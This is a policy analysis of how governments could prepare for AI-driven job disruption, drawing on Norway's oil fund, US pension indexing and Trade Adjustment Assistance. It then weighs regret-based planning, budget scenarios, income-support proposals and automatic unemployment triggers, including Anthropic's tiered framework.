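A Norwegian government committee proposed a fund in 1983 that would take in the oil revenue and pay out only its real return. Yngve Slyngstad, who ran the fund for many years, recalled in *The Lehmkuhl Lecture 2013* that the committee did not assume politicians would manage to save (Slyngstad, 2013). Parliament passed the law in June 1990, when forecasts showed oil production peaking within a few years. For some time the fund existed only on paper, because the government covered its deficit by taking out everything it put in. The government made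 the first net deposit, of 2 billion kroner, in May 1996. By the end of 2024, the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner (roughly $1.7 trillion), according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history*.

The forecasts of an early peak were wrong. *Official forecasts and management of oil windfalls* (Harding and van der Ploeg, 2012) collected the government's projections since the 1970s. Officials kept revising their price and production figures, and they repeatedly raised their estimates of the reserves. These errors did not affect the 1990 law, because it contains no forecast. It requires the government to put all its net oil income into the fund, however much that is, and to withdraw money only when parliament votes for it. If the oil had run out in the 1990s, Norway would have had an empty account and lost almost nothing by creating it.

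Economists often recommend a different approach, which does depend on forecasts. Suppose a country has 100 billion kroner in its fund and expects the oil still in the ground to bring in another 900 billion, valued in today's money. Under the standard theory, it can spend a 4% return on the whole 1,000 billion, or 40 billion a year, and borrow until the oil income arrives. Under the more cautious "bird-in-hand" approach, it spends only the return on money already in the fund, or 4 billion a year.

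If the remaining oil turns out to be worth 400 billion, the first country should have been spending 20 billion a year and has to halve its oil spending, while the cautious country doesn't have to change anything. But if the 900 billion does arrive, the cautious country will have gone without schools or tax cuts it could have afforded years earlier. Harding and van der Ploeg also note that the cautious rule doesn't account for future needs, such as pensions for an aging population.

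In 2001 Norway added a spending rule that does need a forecast. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected real return, which officials put at 4%. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* records that by 2013 the actual return since 1998 had been about 3.5%, and that the government lowered its estimate to 3% in 2017. On a fund of 7.5 trillion kroner, roughly its size at the start of 2017, this cut the guideline for annual spending from 300 billion to 225 billion. The change didn't require amending the 1990 law, which had never specified the percentage.

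The spending rule has had other problems. In 2001 officials expected that it would allow spending of oil revenue to keep rising until at least 2050. The Norwegian government's *Recommends a more gradual phasing in of oil revenues* later reported that this outlook had changed markedly, and advised slower increases. The rule was also supposed to shield the budget from swings in the oil price, but a policy paper from the Economic Research Forum finds that public spending has still tended to rise with oil prices. High prices increase deposits into the fund, which raises the amount that the 4% rule allows the government to spend.

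*The Norwegian Petroleum Fund as Institutionalized Self-Restraint* credits much of the fund's success to skillful political leadership. It probably also helped that there was no surplus to fight over in 1990, so nobody had to give anything up. Norway had also claimed the oil under its part of the seabed in 1963, before anyone found it. A government that wanted a similar fund for AI profits would first have to acquire a claim on them.

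### A pension formula that counted inflation twice

Until the 1970s, US Social Security pensions rose only when Congress voted to raise them. In 1972 Congress made the increases automatic from 1975, so that inflation would no longer erode pensions between votes. Many conservatives supported the change because they thought a formula would cost less than letting politicians compete to offer generous increases before elections.

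Congress mostly automated the increases it had been legislating. A new retiree's pension was a percentage of her average past pay, and when prices rose, the law raised that percentage for both current and future retirees. This was right for current retirees. But future retirees were still working, and their pay was also rising with inflation, so the formula compensated them for inflation twice.

The table shows a simplified case in which prices and pay both rise 10% a year, so that workers are no better off.

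| | Monthly pay | Pension as a share of pay | First monthly pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | 40% | $400 |
| After one year | $1,100 | 44% | $484 |
| After five years | $1,611 | 64% | $1,037 |

If the share had stayed at 40%, the pension after five years would have been $644. The actual formula used average pay over many years and applied lower percentages to higher earnings, which held pensions down as pay rose. In 1972, officials expected wages to grow about 5% a year and prices 2.75%, and at those rates the two effects roughly canceled out.

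Prices then rose 11% in 1974 and 9% in 1975, and pay didn't keep up. A worker with average earnings who retired in 1970 got a pension worth about a third of previous pay. By 1981 the share had risen to more than half, although some of the increase came from raises Congress had voted before the formula started. In 1977 the program's trustees projected a shortfall over the next 75 years equal to about 8% of all taxable pay.

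Congress rewrote the formula that December. It left existing retirees' pensions alone and phased in lower ones for people born from 1917 onward. Some people in the younger group spent years campaigning for the larger pensions that slightly older people received, until a federal commission recommended in 1994 against any change. President Carter said the rewrite would keep Social Security sound until 2030, but wages again grew more slowly than prices, and Congress had to rescue the program in 1983.

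The 1977 method of setting pensions is still in use. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that a new retiree's pension is based on average wages and then rises only with prices. High inflation no longer distorts pensions, but new pensions keep up with economic growth only if wages do. In one of their scenarios, AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. New retirees would then get roughly the same pension as without AI. If wages instead grew 10% a year for a decade, the pension of someone who retired just before that decade would keep its purchasing power, while average pay would rise to 2.6 times its former level.

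### Help that missed most of the people it was for

Politicians foresaw the effects of foreign competition decades before Chinese imports surged. President Kennedy wanted lower tariffs and argued that workers hurt by the change shouldn't bear the full burden. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support, retraining and help with moving.

In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss, and the tariff commission interpreted this test more strictly than Congress had written it. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers as eligible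 between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration tightened it again. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years, and so few workers applied afterwards that one expert thought many people believed the program had been abolished.

Chinese imports eliminated up to two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for workers displaced by imports from any country, covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even if all of those trainees had lost their jobs to Chinese imports, eight years at that rate would have trained fewer than 400,000 people, a fifth of two million. Congress expanded the program substantially in 2009, after most of the jobs had been lost, and let it lapse in 2022.

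*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the official evaluation, tested whether the program helped participants by comparing them with similar unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they hadn't made up the income they lost while training. The evaluation put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making freer trade politically possible. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, used this evaluation to argue that the program was ineffective and costly.

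That comparison has two weaknesses. Workers who enter a retraining program may have worse prospects than those who don't, and four years that include the Great Recession may be too short to see the benefits of training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, the economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers who were approved and rejected for training. He could do this because some of the investigators judging their applications were much more lenient than others, and which one a worker got was largely luck. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in pay during training and earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the gains faded with time.

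Hyman and two colleagues later studied TAA's wage insurance, which for up to two years paid older workers half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Workers just over the qualifying age of 50 earned $18,000 more over four years than those just under it, and the extra taxes they paid covered the cost. Hyman's methods are more convincing than the official comparison, so TAA probably did help many of the workers who got into it.

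The government's broken promise may also have made voters angrier. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that the president's party lost more votes in 2004 from job losses caused by foreign competition than from other job losses. The effect was larger where more workers had been refused TAA.

### What the lasting policies had in common

The GI Bill and Norway's fund adjusted to events without anyone having to predict them. If eight million people had been unemployed in 1946, more veterans would have collected the $20 a week. The 1972 pension formula also adjusted automatically, but it worked only within the range of inflation Congress expected, so a rule that responds to events isn't necessarily safe. A simple calculation using 10% inflation could have revealed the flaw.

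The test for who qualified mattered just as much. An official could determine eligibility for the GI Bill from a military discharge record. For TAA, investigators had to work out why a factory had laid people off, which took months or even years and often ended in refusal. Dynan and colleagues expect the cause of layoffs to be even harder to establish with AI, because AI may affect jobs across the whole economy. If an insurer lays off claims staff after buying AI tools, losing customers and cutting costs, nobody can say for certain which job was lost for which reason. Covering every laid-off worker removes the need to establish the cause, but it costs more, and some of the money goes to people who would soon have found another job without it.

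Norway benefited from having a policy that was easy to amend, because it could lower one percentage and keep the rest. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was also easy to amend, but that did little to help it. Presidents and congressional leaders repeatedly expanded the program to win votes for trade deals, and had less reason to protect it once they had those votes. Unions called it "burial insurance" and put more effort into stopping imports. Veterans and retirees were large, respected groups who could punish a politician for cutting their benefits, while laid-off factory workers had little power.

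Even a popular program can take too long to repair. Congress took five years to correct Social Security's faulty formula, a delay that was expensive but survivable in an economy growing about 3% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would have grown to 3.7 times its size in those five years.

### Plans nobody remembers

These four cases can't show how often advance planning works. The accounts of the GI Bill and Norway's fund cited above include chapters from the same book, *Great Policy Successes*, which chose its cases because they were successes. The two failures are well known because they affected many people and cost a lot of money. Plans that governments never used are much harder to find. During World War II, for example, the National Resources Planning Board drew up ambitious proposals for postwar public works and social insurance, but Congress abolished the board in 1943. The four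 cases also differ in so many ways that no one can tell how much any single feature mattered.

None of the four cases involved a change as large as the one transformative AI could bring. The end of the war came closest. A quarter of the economy switched from public to private spending in about a year, but employers still needed people to do the new work. The GI Bill and TAA both paid for training on the assumption that employers would need the trained workers, which may not hold if AI can do the new jobs too.

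## Which policies would hold up across very different futures?

Many policies that lasted after earlier upheavals adjusted to events without anyone having to predict them. With AI, a government also has to choose among policies that suit very different futures, and its advisers can't agree on how likely each future is. It can still compare the policies by how much it would lose if each turned out to be the wrong choice.

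### Choosing by regret

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy available in that future. The table uses invented numbers. Each entry is a policy's cost plus the harm it fails to prevent, so lower is better, with the regret in brackets. In "job churn", people lose jobs but new ones appear.

| Policy | Small effect | Job churn | Lasting loss of jobs | Worst regret |
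|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 50 (10) | 100 (50) | 50 |
| Targeted support | 10 (10) | 45 (5) | 70 (20) | 20 |
| Large permanent transfer | 40 (40) | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 40 |

Doing nothing is best if AI has little effect, and the large transfer is best in the other two futures. (The transfer comes out slightly ahead under job churn because the targeted program misses many of the people it is meant to help, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.) Targeted support is never the best choice, but it never does more than 20 worse than the best policy for that future. The other two policies could do 40 or 50 worse.

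Other rules can lead to different choices. A government that cares only about limiting the worst outcome would choose the large transfer, because its losses never exceed 50. A government that treats the three futures as equally likely would narrowly favor targeted support. Choosing a rule partly means deciding how much to give up for protection against the worst case, which no calculation can settle.

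Officials can also work backward from a policy to the beliefs that would justify it. Suppose they agree that job churn has a 40% chance. Doing nothing then has the lowest expected loss if the chance of lasting job loss is below 10%, targeted support does if it is between 10% and 32%, and the large transfer does if it is above 32%. An official who puts that chance at 12% and one who puts it at 30% should therefore both choose targeted support, even though they disagree a good deal about the future.

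### Testing a plan until it fails

Real policies face far more than three futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method for such cases, robust decision making, which they developed at RAND. It has four steps:

1. Officials and the people affected agree on goals, and list the possible policies and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
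3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. Officials revise the policy to deal with those failures, or decide that the extra protection isn't worth its price. Then the analysts test it again.

In 2007, a water agency in Southern California tested its 25-year plan against 200 possible futures. The plan relied on pumping more groundwater and recycling much more wastewater, and it took no account of climate change. The analysts counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures. In most of those, three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change cut imported water by more than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened.

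The agency therefore needed a plan that could cope with that combination, rather than agreement on a climate forecast. When the analysts added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. Adding some extra recycling and water storage at the start reduced it to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the result.

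Their other example is from 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had implicitly assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. The RAND analysts varied that assumption along with 16 others, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress paid those owners almost anything.

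The "do nothing" row of the regret table could contain the same mistake. Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief in March 2020, so it probably wouldn't leave millions of people without an income. Doing nothing now may therefore mean paying for a hurried program later.

An important weakness of applying the method to AI is that economists disagree about the basic equations of an AI-run economy, whereas water models rest on well-understood physics. Planners would therefore have to test their policies in several rival models, including some they find implausible. Analysts also choose which futures to test, so a policy's failure in 25 out of 200 doesn't mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing.

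### Fixing only the early steps

The water agency's revised plan is an example of adaptive planning. An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signs to watch, and what to do if they change. It also includes cheap steps that keep later options open.

Planners start by finding the conditions under which a policy stops working, then ask when those conditions might arise. Dutch flood planners, for example, can work out how far the sea would have to rise before a dike is too low, without agreeing on when that will happen. An employment ministry could do something similar with unemployment benefits. Benefits that last 26 weeks are too short once most laid-off people need longer than that to find work, whether this happens in 2029 or 2045.

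The sign has to appear early enough for the next step to take effect. A rise in long-term unemployment is convincing evidence, but by the time it appears, many people have already run out of benefits. A fall in junior hiring would appear sooner, but it could have other causes.

Suppose the government in the regret table adopts targeted support and also prepares the laws and staff to turn it into a large transfer. Staying ready adds 2 to its losses, which become 12 if AI has a small effect and 47 under job churn. If jobs disappear for good, the transfer starts late but still provides most of its benefit, and the loss is 60. The worst regret is then 12, compared with 20 for targeted support alone. But if parliament never makes the switch, that loss rises to 72 and the worst regret to 22, slightly worse than with targeted support alone.

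### Four futures for the US budget

Dynan and colleagues examined how the US federal budget would fare in four futures, without assigning them probabilities. They started from official projections, in which total factor productivity (TFP) in most of the private sector grows 1.1% a year and federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. The table shows unemployment and labor force participation relative to what they would otherwise have been.

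| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job churn | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Lasting job loss | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

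An extra half a percentage point of annual growth, shared by everyone, makes the economy 16% larger after thirty years and lowers the debt by 39% of GDP. That would offset about half of the projected rise in debt, but much of the improvement may be illusory, because 30 of the 39 points come from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. Pensions already being paid rise only with prices, fewer people qualify for health coverage for the poor, and projected spending on things like defense, roads and research falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%. Only 2 points come from extra tax revenue relative to GDP, and the other 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

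Congress hasn't behaved like that in the past. Federal revenue and most federal spending outside pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years. If voters in a richer country want better roads and schools, as they have before, most of the expected 30-point improvement could disappear. A treasury that spent it in advance would be relying on future politicians to restrain spending more than their predecessors did.

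The effect on government debt also depends on the type of income that grows. In the unequal-growth scenario, debt falls by 49% of GDP because the richest fifth pay higher tax rates. The lasting-job-loss scenario has twice as much extra growth but the same fall in debt, because all the extra income goes to capital, and Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes capital income at about 15%. If the richest fifth had received that extra income as the usual mix of wages and profits, debt would have fallen by 94% of GDP.

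They list possible responses to each scenario, and each list includes the responses from the earlier ones. Under shared growth, Congress mainly has to decide whether pensions and public services should keep pace with the economy. Under unequal growth, it could also tax the rich more and spend the money on health insurance subsidies, housing or free services such as preschool. Under job churn, the options also include better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. If the job losses are permanent, they also include public jobs, shorter working weeks, earlier retirement, a universal basic income, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of shares.

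Waiting would let Congress tailor its response to whatever problem appears, but much of the policy debate about Chinese imports took place after the damage had become entrenched. If AI's gains go to a small group of owners, those owners may be powerful enough to block new taxes by the time the statistics are conclusive. Dynan and colleagues therefore see a case for starting small with policies that would be useful in several scenarios, such as a modernized Trade Adjustment Assistance program that the government could expand later. They didn't calculate the cost but think it might be modest, since people will keep losing jobs to trade and technology anyway.

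The original program was about forty years old when Chinese imports surged, and it shows a risk of this approach. A small program can grow quickly only if its funding and eligibility rules allow it to.

### What each proposal depends on

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts proposals for AI and jobs into brakes that slow automation, steers that influence what employers and workers choose, buffers that reduce the harm, and shifts that change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth. It points out that these proposals solve very different problems on very different time scales. A planner who can't predict which problem will arise would also benefit from knowing what each proposal needs to work.

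| Proposal | What has to be true | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Better statistics | Somebody acts on them | Nowhere, but they support nobody by themselves |
| Unemployment insurance | Most people find work within months | Lasting loss of jobs |
| Retraining | Employers will need the new skills for years | Fast automation of the new jobs too |
| Wage insurance | New jobs exist but pay less | Lasting loss of jobs |
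| Basic income | The government can raise enormous sums | Small effect |
| Higher taxes on capital | Capital income is large and can't easily move abroad | Small effect, where they may discourage useful investment |
| Consumption tax | People spend their income, whatever its source | Any future in which poor people get no exemption |

Better statistics are the easiest policy to justify. According to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, the main US government survey records whether companies use AI, but not how or how much. Tawil wants the government to work with AI developers and payroll companies to find out. Researchers could then see whether the companies that use AI most are hiring fewer people or paying them differently.

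The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by the economist Martha Gimbel, recommends unemployment insurance because it already exists and doesn't require officials to decide whether AI caused a layoff. Gimbel asks readers to imagine that the government had created special subsidies for radiologists when experts expected AI to replace them. The money would have gone to a profession that is now in high demand, whereas insurance for everyone pays whichever group turns out to need it.

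US unemployment benefits usually replace only about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, and last 26 weeks. Longer benefits reduce the pressure to look for work, which is a real drawback when people who lose jobs can find new ones but hardly matters when there are no jobs to find. One of Gimbel's readers objected that if AI did every job, the government would have to drop the time limit and the requirement to apply for work, and cover students who had never had a job, which would turn the benefits into a basic income.

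Retraining has a mixed record, and the United States spends less than a fifth as much of its GDP on training and job-search help as the average advanced economy. Dynan and colleagues cite good results from programs that screen applicants and prepare them for industries where local employers are hiring. Tawil notes that technical and health courses seem to raise pay while courses in sales or services probably don't, but that technical jobs look most exposed to AI. He prefers short courses and on-the-job training, so that people lose less if the skill becomes obsolete.

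Wage insurance helps people who have to take a lower-paying job. Under the old trade program, an older worker whose pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year for up to two years. A colleague in the same job who had never earned more than $40,000 would get nothing, which some people consider unfair. Someone who couldn't find a job would also get nothing.

A basic income of $15,000 for every person in the United States would cost more than $5 trillion a year, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is about a sixth of GDP, and nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. If the economy grew 30% a year for five years, the same payment would cost between 4% and 5% of GDP. Basic income is therefore hardest to afford when growth is slow, which is generally when people need it least. But if lasting job loss came with only modest growth,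 people would need the income and the government would struggle to pay for it.

Taxes on capital raise more as income moves from workers to owners, but they can discourage investment or drive it abroad. A consumption tax also collects money from people who live on profits, when they spend them. But it weighs heavily on poor people unless the government exempts a basic amount of spending.

*AI Disruption Plan*, a memo by Horwitz and Moller (2026) for the think tank Third Way, combines several of these policies. They want more apprenticeships, a national unemployment insurance system, and wage insurance for older workers. They would fund these by taxing investment income more like wages, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year, and by taxing gains on inherited assets, which could raise about $20 billion more. The total is about $175 a year for each American, enough for a serious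 training program but far too little for a basic income. They expect AI to disrupt work as electricity and computers did, without permanent job loss, and the plan is much weaker if they are wrong.

Much of the case for these policies doesn't depend on expecting rapid growth. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, yet he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Tawil thinks people who expect a collapse in office work, people who expect slow change and people who expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys could all agree on better data, and on trials of wage insurance and short training courses. He admits that this is closest to what those who expect slow change already want.

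### Policies that could backfire

Some policies that help in one future do harm in another, which is the trouble with doing all of them at once.

Many governments encourage work by making benefits depend on it, which makes sense while jobs are available. But if jobs disappear for good, wage insurance and hiring subsidies would help only people who still have work. Everyone else would lose more than a salary, because many Americans get health insurance from an employer and people who spend years without work build up smaller pensions. A requirement to apply for jobs every week would deny benefits to people who have no jobs to apply for.

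Whether abolishing payroll taxes would help depends on how much AI costs. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ, which could save many jobs if AI costs nearly as much as a person. If AI costs a tenth as much, employers will switch to AI anyway, and the government will have given up its main source of money for pensions just as more people need support.

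Other policies do harm if jobs remain plentiful. A lower retirement age would free up jobs if they became permanently scarce, but otherwise it would add to the debt and leave an aging country short of workers. It would also be very hard to reverse, since retirees could vote against raising the age again. A basic income that replaced existing benefits could leave disabled people and poor families worse off, because it would spread the same money over everyone.

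A policy tied to jobs can still be worth having, but it is dangerous to make a job the only way to get an income or medical care. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% thought a world where most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment. Public jobs caring for children and old people could meet some of the demand for guaranteed work.

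### Resilience before superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should worry less about which future will arrive and more about how well they could cope with any of them. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They reject basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate it from.

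They think compromise between rival views of AI often fails because a defense against one danger can worsen another. Letting only a few companies build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. They recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens. Most of their proposals would help however AI develops, including technical experts in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a stronger safety net.

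They also favor promoting competition and openly available models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Promoting open models fits poorly with their own principle that a policy should at least do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan shortens the advice to improving resilience and promoting the spread of AI. Subsidizing that spread would be a poor choice if AI were destroying jobs faster than people could find new ones.

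AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. Since 2025, AI's abilities have grown very quickly, which gives the paper some support, but most companies still use AI lightly, which gives the other side some. The safety net and the early warning systems would be useful whichever side is right, so a government can build them without settling the argument.

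### Is a robust policy too weak?

People who expect a sudden upheaval can object that policies acceptable to everyone are bound to be timid. Better statistics and a trial of wage insurance would do little for 40 million people without work. The methods can also favor timid policies. If planners simply count failures, a policy that does well in 190 of 200 futures looks excellent, even if the other ten are disasters.

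Planners can avoid this by accounting for how bad each failure would be. Suppose lasting job loss in the regret table would do 300 units of harm instead of 100, and each policy still prevents the same share of it. The regret of targeted support in that future rises from 20 to 120, while the worst regret of the large transfer stays at 40. Planners using the same rule would now choose the large transfer, as they would for any harm above 140. Choosing by regret can therefore lead to drastic policies if planners include the extreme case in the table and estimate its harm honestly.

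The four budget scenarios don't go that far. In the most disruptive one, AI lowers labor force participation by 4 percentage points, which is close to the median forecast for rapid AI progress among economists in the Karger survey. The low end of those economists' range implies a fall more than three times as large, even after allowing for an aging population. A policy could therefore work in all four scenarios and still fail in a future that many economists consider possible.

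## Can policy be written now to start only when it is needed?

A policy mild enough to suit every possible future may be far too weak for the worst one. Legislators could instead write a stronger policy now and have a measurement trigger it, so that nobody has to forecast the date. But they would need a statistic that shows the upheaval in time, and in late 2026 the main candidates conflict.

### Indicator, threshold, response, off-switch

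A trigger has four parts: an indicator, a threshold, a response and an off-switch. The US unemployment system has had one since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high, a program called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks of benefits to the usual 26. In one version of the rule, the indicator is the state's average unemployment rate over three months, the threshold is 6.5%, and the response is 13 more weeks.

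A law that starts benefits automatically also needs a rule for ending them, which is easy to neglect. Suppose a law adds 26 weeks of benefits, and a woman has drawn six of them when her state's unemployment rate drops below the threshold. She loses the other 20 weeks at once under a "hard landing" but keeps some or all of them under a "soft landing." Legislators also need to stop benefits from switching on and off with every small change in the rate. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* describes a pandemic-era bill that would have ended a benefit in a state only when the state's three-month average was below 7.5% and the national average was below 5.5% after falling for two months in a row.

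### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States in which the responses depend on how much damage AI does to jobs. The main trigger is the unemployment rate, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Anthropic also wants officials to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share.

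| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, training grants, tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, aid to the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
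| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public wealth fund, more public spending on jobs such as care work |

In today's labor force, 5% unemployment is about 8.5 million people and 10% is about 17 million. Tier 3 has no set unemployment rate. US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020 and at about 25% in 1933, so the choice of peak could change the Tier 3 threshold by about 17 million people.

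Tier 1 doesn't really depend on a trigger. Unemployment is only 4.0%, and Anthropic wants those measures in place before any disruption is visible, partly because investment accounts take years to grow. In Tier 2, Anthropic would also support rules that control how fast companies replace workers. These rules would have to cover every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. In Tier 3, benefits would gradually move toward the same basic amount for everyone, because paying people according to their old salaries gets harder to justify once they have been out of work for years.

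Policies written now to start only when needed require three things to be in place before they can work. Statistical agencies need much better data on how companies use AI, including mandatory reports from AI developers. The government needs a small unit like the Council of Economic Advisers to interpret the data and warn when a response is due. And states need computer systems that can pay a sudden wave of claims.

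Anthropic expects to withdraw some Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures if job losses turn out to be permanent, because those measures would strengthen the link between having a job and having an income. Tax credits for keeping staff are an obvious candidate for withdrawal. Wage insurance also seems to strengthen that link, yet Tier 3 would make it more generous.

Congress couldn't pass the framework as it stands because it doesn't specify how long unemployment has to stay at 10% before Tier 2 starts, what happens at 7%, or what unemployment rate ends each tier. The recommendations also assume AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they aren't meant for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

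Anthropic has an interest in these proposals because it sells the technology that might displace people, and governments may be more willing to allow that if a plan exists for those who lose their jobs. Its concrete proposals would mostly cost taxpayers money. Anthropic promises to pay its fair share under the new taxes in Tier 3 but isn't ready to back a particular tax. But the mandatory reports and the limits on the pace of job losses would apply to Anthropic too.

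### A dividend, and a trigger for buying shares

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress in 2026. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes him comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labor force participation, falling or stagnant pay in affected industries, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. He wants economic conditions, "not political discretion", to start the program. It would fund payments to Americans, retraining, and oversight of AI.

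Part of the money would come from a tax on commercial AI use, and part from warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $100 and the government's warrants let it buy them at $500. If the price never passes $500, the warrants are worth nothing. If it reaches $800, the government makes $300 a share. Warrants therefore work as a trigger that doesn't depend on an official statistic. But they track shareholders' gains, not workers' losses. If competition made AI very cheap, it could replace millions of people while AI companies earned little, and the warrants would pay nothing.

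Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying shares for the public once the capital share of national income passes a preset level. But investors bid up share prices when they expect higher profits, well before those profits appear in the national accounts, so the government would probably start buying after much of the price rise. Warrants issued today would avoid this by fixing the purchase price in advance.

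The table compares the indicators in these proposals with recent US figures.

| Proposal | Indicator | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unemployment | 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier |
| Bores | Labor force participation | 61.8%, with about a million fewer people in the labor force than a year earlier |
| Bores | Pay | Up 3% in a year, the smallest rise in almost six years |
| Bores | Productivity without job growth | Output per hour up 2.1%, jobs up about 0.5% |
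| Dynan and colleagues | Capital share | 47%, the highest since 1947 |

The wage comparison, from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), covers all private workers, whereas Bores would look only at affected industries. Anthropic's trigger would start nothing beyond Tier 1, but under the others the government might already be sending out checks or buying shares, depending on thresholds that neither Bores nor Dynan and colleagues specify. Yet older trends and lower immigration could explain much of what the table shows.

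### The record of Extended Benefits

The US unemployment insurance program with a built-in trigger has not worked well. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes its role in past recessions as "exceedingly limited" and attributes this to flawed triggers. Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times instead. The program rarely starts because states may opt out of the less strict versions of the trigger. It can also start late. In the recession that began in December 2007, national unemployment didn't pass 6.5% until October 2008.

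*Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022) tested 18 formulas for extending unemployment benefits by simulating people's work histories in each state and applying each formula to the years 2001 to 2015. Every formula paid benefits for longer when a state's unemployment was high. One added 26 weeks at 6.5% unemployment, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%. Twelve also had an early-warning rule, based on the economist Claudia Sahm's work, that starts extra benefits when the three-month average of unemployment is half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year.

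Congress's improvised benefit extensions after the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions compared surprisingly well with common automatic designs. They covered about as many weeks, and more of those weeks went to people in places and months where jobs were scarce. Adding the early-warning rule never improved the targeting, because the rule can start benefits while unemployment is still low. In individual states, unemployment often stayed flat or fell after the rule was triggered, partly because early state estimates are inaccurate. The rule gave far fewer false alarms with national data.

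The study's measure of targeting leaves out the uncertainty people faced. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to zero. Jonathan Gruber, one of the three economists, told MIT News that automatic triggers would remove that uncertainty at little extra cost, since Congress extends benefits anyway. They look expensive in budget estimates, though, because the Congressional Budget Office's current-law baseline includes no future emergency extensions.

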